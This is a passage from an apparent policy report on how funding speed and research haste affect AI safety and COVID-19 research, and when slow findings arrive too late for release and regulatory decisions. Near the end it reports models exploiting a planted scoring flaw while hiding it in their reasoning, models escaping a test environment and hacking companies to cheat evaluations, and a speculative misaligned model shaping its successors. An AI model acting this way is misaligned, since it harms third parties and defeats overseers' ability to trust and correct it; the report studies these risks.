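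Much of the research it chose does not depend on any current model. For example, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control advanced AI, and a Stanford team is working on a more predictable way to train models. A few extra months of review probably do less harm to such projects than to a test of a model that its developer is about to replace.

The AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, was not especially quick either. It issued calls for proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, named the winners sometime after June 2025. The organization that had managed the fund announced that June that it was closing, and the Forum took over,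 which may have added to the delay.

Small grants can move faster because each decision puts less money at risk. In mid-2026, Manifund, a website where researchers post proposals and donors comment on them publicly, approved a small grant to test chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects the way it reached its answer. The applicant already had preliminary results from 10 open-weight models and wanted money to use others. An outside grant recommender backed the proposal at about the same time. It is unclear how long the applicant had waited before that, so this grant does not show how long Manifund's whole process takes.

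| Program | Time from application to award | Awards and money |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 call | 2 to 5 months to the start of work, as planned | 20 projects listed, up to $500,000 each |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | About 4 months, as planned | About $40 million planned over five months, typically $50,000 to $5 million per grant |
| Alignment Project, first round | Less than a year | 60 awards from over 800 applications; £27 million available in total |
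| AI Safety Fund, calls of late 2024 | About six months or more | 11 awards from over 100 proposals; over $5 million |
| Manifund, faithfulness grant | Unclear | $25,000 to $37,000 sought |

All of the larger programs, except perhaps the Alignment Project, probably have shorter waits than the 8 to 20 months that NIAID quotes applicants. But two of these waits are targets, which funders do not always meet, as UKRI found in 2020.

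### What nobody has measured

None of these programs seems to have a published independent evaluation. The evidence is mostly announcements by funders and universities, plus a few papers that acknowledge a funder. UKRI, by contrast, hired outside evaluators within two years of its first COVID-19 awards.

Some people close to the field think the grants made a large difference. A commenter on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* credits one grantmaker with funding dozens of projects, and believes that many of the people who ran them would otherwise have worked in another field. If so, the grants added researchers to the field as well as speeding up existing work. But this is one person's impression, and the early papers on the Schmidt topics suggest that at least some applicants were working on safety anyway.

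To find out, an evaluator would need to know when each project's team applied, got a decision, received the money and first made a result public. The evaluator would also need to know what other funding the team had, which models it tested and whether anyone used the findings. Funders already hold some of this information. They could make the rest easier to trace by asking grantees to name the specific funding call in their papers, since a general thank-you to Open Philanthropy could refer to any of several calls.

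The Alignment Project offers a good chance to compare funded applicants with unsuccessful ones, which Fast Grants never did. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving 41 that passed the first screen but received no funding in that round.

### Money, people, computing power and access

Faster decisions alone would have saved the Schmidt projects only a little time, because the research itself takes up most of the schedule. If the funder had approved them all the day after the April deadline and the teams had started at once, final results would have been due about 20 to 26 months after o1-preview, instead of 22 to 30. The six months between o1-preview and the opening of the call were longer than the planned wait between applying and starting work. A permanent call covering new capabilities as they appeared could have removed much of that six-month delay.

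Keeping a call open requires staff, and funders say they don't have enough. According to Coefficient Giving, the main obstacles at the start of 2025 were funding and talent, but in 2026 its staff emphasized a shortage of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, but who depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and check opportunities. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

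There may also be a shortage of applicants. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders get no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. Both posts are recruitment appeals, so their writers had a reason to stress the shortages. The Alignment Project rejected more than nine in ten of its applicants. These accounts are compatible if the shortage is mainly outside academic research. The founders' appeal lists gaps such as security software for AI companies and policy advice in neglected countries, which few university labs would offer.

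New researchers and organizations also take years to develop. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made a $250,000 grant, its first to the student-run project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder making an emergency grant in 2025 could draw on those people but could not have trained them in time.

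Computing power limits what researchers can study even after they get a grant. Zheng and colleagues write that a lack of it restricted them to fairly small models and a modest amount of training data. AI developers have far more computing power, though they use most of it for other things. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels, that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week. Even a share that small could be much more than a university team can afford.

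A grant can pay for millions of queries to a closed model, but not for its weights, and some companies show users only a summary of the chain of thought. An AI-written review of the Manifund proposal lists these summaries as a weakness because they limit what the study can establish about the most advanced models. The Hawthorne study depended on changing its models' internal activity, and one of Wiegreffe's planned methods involves switching off some of a model's internal pathways. Outside researchers need the model's weights to do either.

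Access is probably the biggest constraint on research into the leading closed models, since faster or larger grants do not remove it. For research on open models, the slowest step is usually the study itself. More staff and computing power might shorten it, which is an argument for larger grants as well as faster ones.

### The move to larger grants

Schmidt Sciences offered larger grants the following year. Its 2026 call had one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more, both for one to three years, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. The funder was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier and preferred collaborations between several labs. Schmidt Sciences says one of the program's goals is to advance approaches "resistant to obsolescence from fast-evolving technology".

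The dates make it doubtful that this was a verdict on the smaller, quicker grants of 2025. Applications for the 2026 call closed on May 17, and no 2025 project that started on schedule was due to finish before July. Schmidt Sciences may have seen early results, or it may just have had more money and wanted to try something different. Its interest in lasting results was not new, since in 2025 it had already asked for "generalizable insights rather than isolated model evaluations".

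The longer a grant runs, the more it matters that the research stays useful as models change. A three-year project that starts at the end of 2026 will finish at the end of 2029. By then, developers will have replaced every model that was on sale when the project began, probably many times.

Zheng and colleagues provide a small example of how a finding can age. In a later version of their paper, they repeated their tests on Qwen3.6, a larger model from 2026. With a suitable prompt and no extra training, it handled 91 percent of conflicting instructions correctly. Their method added only 1.5 points, compared with 17 points for the 8-billion-parameter model from 2025. The safety improvement held up better, with training still reducing the attackers' success rate on the disguised harmful requests from 30 to 24 percent. The newer model's size may explain some of the difference, but a team that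 had tested only the 2025 models would not have known which of the two benefits would last.

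## What fast research cost in quality

Haste can lead a funder to pick the wrong projects, researchers to design or run a study badly, and a journal to publish the result before anyone has checked it properly. These problems need different remedies. Giving the funder more time does not help if a good team then rushes the work. If a trial enrolled too few patients, a careful journal can reject it but cannot fix the sample size.

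There is little evidence about how hasty funding decisions affected quality. Some rapid calls in 2020 drew weak applications, but the panels could reject them. Nobody seems to have compared projects a funder chose quickly with projects it chose slowly. At least one COVID-19 grant turned out very well. The MRC and NIHR, which ran the UK's rapid calls, helped pay for RECOVERY, the trial that found the first drug shown to reduce deaths from the disease. Most of the evidence concerns hasty studies and hasty publication, whose effects are hard to separate because the same research was often both done and published in a hurry.

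### COVID-19 papers compared with other papers

*Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) matched 539 COVID-19 papers with 539 papers of the same study types from the same journals a year earlier. The journals accepted the COVID-19 papers a median of 13 days after submission, compared with 110 days for the earlier papers.

The COVID-19 papers also had weaker methods. Case series, which describe a group of patients without a comparison group, scored 3.3 out of 5 on a standard checklist, compared with 4.3 for the earlier ones. Cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, scored 5.8 out of 8, compared with 7.1.

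About two fifths of the gap in case series scores comes from one checklist item, which asks whether the researchers followed their patients for long enough. In the earlier case series, 97 percent did, compared with 57 percent in the COVID-19 ones. The COVID-19 papers dated from before mid-May 2020, when the disease was less than six months old. More time for peer review would not have closed this part of the gap unless the journals had also asked researchers to collect more data.

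Jung and colleagues also tested whether papers accepted more quickly had lower scores. They did for case series and cohort studies, but not for two other types of study. The test seems to have included the earlier papers too, because it covered more papers than the COVID-19 group contained. If so, nearly all the quickly accepted papers were about COVID-19, and the test could not separate the effect of speed from the effect of the subject.

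Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Following the science?*, compared COVID-19 papers with other papers from the same months of 2020, using a sample of 165 from four leading medical journals. They rated 33 percent of the COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, compared with 73 percent of the others. The gap hardly changed when they adjusted for study design, journal, funding and publication date. Seven of the 54 COVID-19 papers later needed a retraction or major correction, while none of the others did. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* also found that COVID-19 research was of lower quality than other research from the same journals and period.

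All these papers came out in the same period, so general disruption at the journals can't easily explain the difference. But the COVID-19 researchers had had less time. The median COVID-19 paper in the Quinn sample covered 96 people and followed them for 4 weeks, while the median paper on another subject covered 815 people and followed them for a year. A heart disease trial published in April 2020 had probably begun years before. The comparison therefore measures what readers lose by getting the first results on a new disease instead of mature results on an old one. They might reasonably accept that loss if the alternative was no results.

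The COVID-19 papers included 72 percent of the details that reporting guidelines call for, compared with 84 percent for the other papers. Quinn and colleagues saw no excuse for this, because describing a study properly takes only days.

### What peer reviewers asked for

The best evidence about hasty publication comes from reviewers' reports. In *No time for that now!*, Horbach (2021) studied the review files for 30 articles in the British Medical Journal (BMJ) and eLife, which make such files public. Ten were about COVID-19, ten were about other subjects but came out during the pandemic, and ten had come out a year earlier.

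The COVID-19 articles took an average of 84 days from submission to publication, compared with about 200 days for each of the other groups. Their reviewers wrote nearly as many words, and more per page because the articles were shorter. But they made fewer requests for additional experiments or data, and often made those requests only if the authors could get the results quickly. All ten COVID-19 articles needed one round of review, while the others averaged 1.6. eLife's editors accepted one paper because its subject was so important, although they told the authors that it added less to their earlier work than the journal usually liked.

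Some of this leniency was deliberate. In *Publishing in the time of COVID-19*, eLife asked its editors to accept papers that could stand as they were, even if more data would make them stronger. The journal explained that many authors would be unable to do more experiments for the foreseeable future. If new data were needed to support a claim, the authors could weaken the claim instead.

Horbach's sample is small and contains only accepted papers, so it can't show whether the journals accepted papers they should have rejected. The extra experiments that reviewers request also aren't always worthwhile. *Peer Review in a General Medical Research Journal*, which covered 5,013 manuscripts at one journal, found no sign that review quality fell during the pandemic, but it included manuscripts on all subjects and could have missed a decline limited to COVID-19 papers. Together, the two studies suggest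 that reviewers kept reading carefully but settled for less evidence when the subject was urgent.

### Small trials and duplicate trials

The best-known example of weak early evidence concerns hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug. In March 2020, Gautret, Lagier and colleagues reported in *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* that the drug helped patients clear the virus. They had data on 36 patients and had not randomly assigned them to treatment. They left out six treated patients who did not complete the study, including three who went into intensive care and one who died. The journal accepted the paper within about a day and retracted it in 2024.

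This study was badly designed, and the journal published it hastily. A slower review might have kept it out of the journal but could not have made its data good evidence about the drug. According to Jung and colleagues, an official US registry listed 230 COVID-19 trials involving hydroxychloroquine by June 30, 2020.

Most early trials of COVID-19 treatments were too small to show reliably whether the treatments worked. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* found 689 planned, ongoing or finished trials by April 9, 2020. About three quarters assigned patients at random, the best protection against comparing groups that differ from the start, but half planned to enroll 120 people or fewer. In a larger set of trials, Bugin and Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that only about 5 percent of treatment arms were both randomized and large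 enough to give a reliable answer (*Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials*, 2021).

The median treatment trial in *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* planned for a total of 100 patients, too few to reliably detect a benefit the size of dexamethasone's. In RECOVERY, 25.7 percent of patients on usual care died within 28 days, compared with 22.9 percent of those who got the steroid. With 50 patients in each group, those rates would mean about 13 deaths against 11 or 12, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* cites an analysis of US trials in which the late-stage ones had less than a 25 percent chance of detecting a drug that cut deaths by a fifth.

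Small trials can also make a useless drug look good. By the usual statistical standard, a drug with no effect will appear beneficial in about one trial in 40. The worldwide count included 110 trials of hydroxychloroquine alone, so two or three could be expected to favor the drug by luck. Professional heart associations note in *Randomized Trials Fit for the 21st Century* that benefits seen in many small COVID-19 trials did not show up as fewer deaths in the large ones.

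The 689 trials aimed to enroll almost 400,000 people, about 60 times as many as RECOVERY needed to test dexamethasone, but too many teams worked separately. In *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) studied 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. Only 4.1 percent exactly repeated an earlier trial's question, but 82 percent resembled an earlier trial in treatment, stage and type of patient. Many differed only in small choices about what to measure, such as the time until death instead of the death rate, which made their results harder to combine. Nearly a quarter had serious trouble recruiting, in some places probably because they were competing for the same patients.

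Hutchinson and colleagues judged fewer than a third of the trials they could fully assess to be informative, meaning that a trial was well designed, could recruit enough people and did not repeat another. This is probably too harsh. They counted a late-stage trial as well designed only if neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the treatment, and more than half failed that requirement, as RECOVERY would have. Such blinding matters much less when the outcome is death than when it is a patient's report of feeling better.

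It is also unclear whether trials were worse than usual. Smith, DeVito and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*, compared the registered plans of 818 COVID-19 drug trials with those of 844 trials from 2019. The plans included a control group for 87 percent of the COVID-19 trials and 75 percent of the 2019 trials. This advantage disappeared when they compared the COVID-19 trials with a second set, for illnesses more like COVID-19, and the COVID-19 trials used blinding less often than that set. Smith and colleagues called their findings inconclusive. They also criticized Jung and colleagues for not adjusting for other differences between the papers, such as how early in a drug's development each trial took place.

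Smith and colleagues studied trial plans, which may look better than the trials that followed, and they did not test whether the trials were large enough. Still, their findings make it hard to blame the pandemic for every badly designed trial, because medicine had many badly designed trials before 2020.

### The RECOVERY trial

The RECOVERY trial, run by researchers at the University of Oxford, faced the same time pressure and produced reliable answers. It enrolled its first patients on March 19, 2020, nine days after the researchers submitted their protocol, the plan for how the trial would run. By June 8, it had enrolled 11,303 patients at about 175 hospital organizations across the UK.

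A computer assigned patients at random to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) compared 2,104 patients assigned dexamethasone with 4,321 assigned usual care alone. The drug helped the sickest patients most. Of patients on ventilators, 29.3 percent died in the dexamethasone group and 41.4 percent in the usual care group. Among those getting oxygen without a ventilator, the figures were 23.3 and 26.2 percent. Patients who needed no help with breathing did not benefit, and may have done slightly worse. Doctors could not have learned which patients to treat from a much smaller trial.

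*Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) explains how the trial could be both fast and rigorous. Its designers removed almost everything that did not help answer the main question. Patients got a three-page information leaflet instead of a long consent form, and hospital staff could train themselves in 20 minutes. Doctors decided who was eligible without special laboratory tests. They filled in one short online form when a patient joined and another at discharge, death or 28 days.

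The researchers got much of the remaining information from records that the National Health Service (NHS) already kept. Each patient has an NHS number, which let the team follow people who moved between hospitals. They had complete information on the main outcome for 99.9 percent of the patients in the dexamethasone comparison. Much of this approach came from ISIS-2, a large heart attack trial of the 1980s.

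The team made compromises. Patients and doctors knew who was getting dexamethasone, and 8 percent of the usual care group received it anyway. By chance, the dexamethasone group was about a year older on average, so the researchers added an adjustment for age that was not in their original plan. They reported this, and the results were similar without the adjustment. They could not calculate the sample size they needed in advance because nobody knew the death rate. A committee chose it during the trial, without seeing which treatment was doing better.

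The team also released its findings quickly. It announced the dexamethasone result on June 16, eight days after recruitment to that part of the trial closed, and a journal published the reviewed paper on July 17. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, found only trivial differences between the announcement and the paper. They estimate that about 260 fewer UK patients died in the month after the announcement because doctors could use the result. They assume that every hospital began using the drug at once, so their estimate is probably somewhat high, but waiting for the journal would have lost most of the benefit.

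RECOVERY could have been faster still. It recruited only 10 to 15 percent of eligible patients, and the rate at individual hospitals ranged from 3 to 80 percent. Knowlson and Torgerson calculate that if half of eligible patients had joined, the result could have come on April 9, and almost 2,900 lives might have been saved by mid-July. That date is too early, because patients who joined at the start of April could not have completed the 28 days of follow-up until the end of the month, and many people were admitted in the meantime. Even so, a trial that recruits a larger share of eligible patients finishes sooner and is just as reliable.

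Few countries could have copied RECOVERY at short notice, because it relied on a national health service with linked records and on researchers who knew how to run large, simple trials.

### Whether reasoning models report what influenced them

AI safety has no comparable set of matched papers, so the best evidence comes from following individual findings. One of the most influential appeared less than six weeks after Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, asked whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer.

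The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, or hidden data that contained the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. They then checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases, and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 percent.

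In another experiment, researchers trained models on tasks with a planted scoring flaw that let wrong answers earn full marks. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six versions, they mentioned it in less than 2 percent of their chains of thought.

Many readers took the study to mean that chains of thought are unreliable. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, challenged this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. METR suspected that the hints had been too easy. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing out any reasoning, so the hint doesn't need to appear in the chain. METR then used harder hints that took several steps to work out, and the models almost always wrote those steps down. Even when a model did not say it had used a hint, a second model could usually tell from reading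 its chain.

The original measurements held up under this challenge, but the broad lesson many readers had drawn from them did not. Chen and colleagues had warned that their tasks did not require a chain of thought. They had concluded that reading the chain could catch some bad behavior but not rule it out, which is compatible with what METR found. The remaining disagreement is about how often dangerous behavior will need written reasoning, which Sarah Wiegreffe's team at Maryland is now funded to study.

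Speed probably doesn't explain why the first study was narrow. Easy hints were a reasonable place to start, and a team with another year might have chosen them too. Quick publication also let METR test the limits of the result about four months later, while the models were still in use. The narrow result hurt people who acted on the headline before then, for instance by giving up on reading chains of thought.

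### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, contained a plainer mistake. It studied what reasoning models can do rather than how they cause harm, but whether their written steps reflect a general ability to reason also matters for safety. The researchers tested models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily harder. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but above a certain difficulty their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that level, they also began to write less, although they had room to write more.

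One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. Another was a river crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may stay with whom.

Within days, Alex Lawsen posted a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). It pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple's researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to solve it. The reply also argued that the models could not write out the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions within their output limit, and that they did well when asked for a short program to produce the moves. Lawsen had written the reply partly as a joke, with help from an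 AI model, and later acknowledged that it contained mistakes.

The argument about length explains only some of the failures. The models could write about 64,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. At roughly ten tokens a move, a solution for 15 disks would be far too long, but one for 10 disks would fit easily. The models already failed at around 10 disks.

In July, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Given only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But they still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when allowed to solve it a few moves at a time. The claim about river crossings was overturned within about a month, but the finding that models fail at long sequences of moves held up for the models of that time.

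With a short computer program and perhaps an afternoon's work, Apple's team could have checked whether each puzzle was solvable. They had time, since their paper appeared more than three months after the newest model it tested. They didn't run this check, and more months of work would not necessarily have led them to do so. NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, accepted the paper later that year, so its peer reviewers did not treat the mistake as fatal.

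These two cases show how an early finding can change, but not how often. Both became famous partly because people argued over them. Most quick papers don't get that scrutiny, so their errors may stay in the literature.

### Weak methods in slower research

Broader reviews of the field have found problems that have little to do with release dates. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system schemes when it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.

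Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI scheming, like earlier research on ape language, relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions, and lacked a clear theory of what it was looking for. They say researchers in both fields also tended to describe behavior in human terms. If a model gives a false answer after reading a prompt that urges it to reach a goal above all else, it may have a hidden aim, or it may be following the prompt. To tell the difference, researchers need to compare its answers with those it gives after a neutral prompt. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because the risk from scheming could be serious.

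Slow research can also go wrong without a good control, as one ape language project did. The psychologist Herbert Terrace's team spent almost four years teaching signs to a chimpanzee called Nim. Terrace believed that Nim was forming sentences, until a close study of the videotapes showed that Nim was largely copying the teachers.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, have similar weaknesses. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), an Oxford-led review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences to see whether each measures what it is supposed to measure. Many were presented as tests of something broad, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or agreed definition of it. Only 16 percent used statistical methods to check whether a difference between models could be due to chance.

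All of these benchmarks had been peer reviewed. The missing statistics are easy to calculate once the results are in, and researchers left them out mainly because reviewers and readers did not insist on them. Time pressure could still have played a part, since conference review is faster than review at most journals and a competitive field may reward publishing first.

### Careful studies of old models

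A rigorous study can also arrive too late to answer the question its readers have. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people make medical decisions. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three models or to a control group that could use any other source, such as a search engine. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help.

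On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who used the models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than the control group. They often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. A safety test of the models alone would not have detected these problems.

One of the three models was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. The researchers posted a preprint in April 2025, and the journal article appeared in February 2026, 21 months after the model's release. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5. Gabashvili found that such delays are common. The study doesn't show whether a newer model would ask users better questions, so a health service deciding in 2026 whether to recommend a current chatbot would need a new trial.

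The study has lasting value because it showed that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do when using the model. Anyone testing a newer chatbot can reuse its design.

About half of the delay in this case came after the preprint, so publishing early removed much of the wait for readers who were willing to use unreviewed results. Shortening the 11 months before the preprint would have meant recruiting faster or starting sooner, as RECOVERY did, or using fewer participants, as most COVID-19 trials did.

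### How far speed explains the failures

Speed alone explains some of the weakness in early COVID-19 papers. A three-month study cannot follow patients for a year, and reviewers who want a result quickly will ask for less. But this mostly limited how much the papers could show. They became misleading when researchers or readers drew conclusions that such short studies could not support.

The treatment trials failed more because they were small and duplicated each other than because they were rushed. RECOVERY started as early as many of them and finished sooner than most. Taking twice as long to plan would not have made the others much more useful if each had still enrolled 100 patients. Hutchinson and colleagues likewise attribute the problems to long-standing weaknesses in clinical research that the pandemic probably made worse.

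Time pressure did affect study design, and it caused some of the duplication. A hospital team in a hurry can start its own small trial next week, but it can't create a national network by then. Rushed researchers therefore tend to do what they can do alone, unless someone has already built a larger project they can join. Better preparation could have prevented the duplication that came from haste.

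The evidence is too thin for a firm estimate of how much speed has reduced the quality of AI safety research. Researchers could have fixed Apple's unsolvable puzzles and the missing statistics in benchmarks in hours or days. The limits of Anthropic's hint experiment came from its design, and METR found them by running a different experiment rather than by taking longer. More time would probably help most in studies of slow changes, such as how people's use of a model changes over a year.

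## Which decisions close before slow research can inform them

A study can take an extra year without harm if nobody needs its result that year. Delay is harmful when someone has to decide before the result arrives, would have decided differently with it, and can't easily change course afterwards. A mistaken decision that is easy to reverse does damage only until the study comes out and someone acts on it, whereas one that is hard to reverse can do permanent damage.

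### The value of waiting to learn

Economists first analyzed this problem for land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area before anyone knows how valuable it will be if left wild. A developer who waits can still build later, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

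The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing has a value of 10 if the model is safe and −60 if it is dangerous, and that there is a 10 percent chance of danger. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average, and never publishing is worth 0, so a company that considered only those two options would publish. But if a study were certain to reveal any danger, and waiting for it reduced the value by 1 whatever it found, then waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average.

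In general, leaving false alarms aside, it pays to wait if

c < p × d × L

where c is the cost of waiting, p the probability that the model is dangerous, d the chance that the study would detect the danger, and L the loss that the company would then avoid. Even a study that caught only half of all dangerous models would be worth waiting for in this example, because 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3. The answer changes if the company can withdraw the model. Suppose that a dangerous release would then cost only 5, including the harm done before the withdrawal. Even a perfect study would save just 0.5 on average, so the company should release the model and study it at the same time.

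Arrow and Fisher's argument works best when the information will arrive whether or not anyone acts, but some information about AI comes only from using it. One part of this problem is that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended making choices that would be easy to correct later. The evidence dilemma includes the same problem for government responses, since a rule that lawmakers adopt too early may also be hard to remove.

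### Releasing a model

The developer usually decides when to release a model, though governments have begun to intervene. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay, the US government used export controls to delay Claude Fable's deployment and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't reverse the release. Users can then remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring them. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can still withdraw it, but would lose revenue and annoy customers, so withdrawing it is harder than postponing the release would have been.

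Outside evaluators often get only about a week with a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing times that developers and evaluators disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model compiled the list, and humans spot-checked it. Many companies disclosed no times, so the list gives examples rather than a reliable average.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
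|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI, the US government's AI testing center | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, describes "at least 20 business days" (four weeks) of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This is a guideline rather than a fixed minimum, and a developer's own staff may test for longer than outsiders do, so a short window for outsiders does not necessarily fall short of the code. Of the evaluators in the table, only METR came close to four weeks,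 first getting access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before release.

A week may be enough to run tests an evaluator has already prepared, but probably not to invent new ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

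### Training and building the next model

A developer's research staff decide how to train its next model, and outsiders seldom know when. Some of these choices are expensive to change after the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to have time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it pursues the goals its developers intend.

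Later stages of training are easier to repeat. One plan on Anthropic's alignment research blog is to look for signs of misalignment, rewind the later training as far as necessary, and try again with what the team has learned. So a finding that comes too late for one model can often be used in the next, unless developers have already built newer methods on a flawed method, as they may have with reasoning models.

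Developers also use new models to help build later ones, and they start before outsiders can study the new models. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. That was six weeks before the company announced the model and more than three months before the public got access to a model of the same class. An academic who began work in June could still influence how Anthropic protected the public, but was too late to affect how its staff used Mythos that spring.

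METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that testing a model just before its public release is too late for some risks. Before then, staff could misuse the model, the model could act against its developer's intentions, or someone could steal the weights. METR wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities earlier.

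Several incidents in 2026 supported this view. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests. In both cases, the developer was running the models without safeguards it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

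*Beware delaying public deployment* describes a more speculative danger. If a company lets a misaligned model take over its AI research, that model could shape the goals of its successors. Testing a much later model before its release might be too late, because that model could be capable enough to hide the problem. This would require AI systems to do research with very little human supervision. The danger is a reason to study sabotage by current models before companies let later ones work with so little supervision.

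### Setting rules and standards

Laws, regulations and standards become harder to change in stages. A research finding can change a draft fairly easily, but changing a law after it has passed usually means negotiating again, by which time companies have spent money complying with the first version.

Drafters can make some parts of a law easier to change. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, six weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. Since then, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from computing power used when the model runs, which a training threshold does not count. Research on reasoning models came too late for the original text, but the Act lets the European Commission adjust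 the threshold without a new law.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model to the public. New York's RAISE Act has the same requirement and takes effect at the start of 2027. Because the deadline is public release, a company's staff can use the model for months before the assessment is due.

There is still time for research to inform a US federal law on this. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Research on how to do these assessments well would have less effect once Congress had passed a bill. Chances to influence policy can also arise suddenly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht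 (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI development in the near future, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one by then.

### What users and businesses come to depend on

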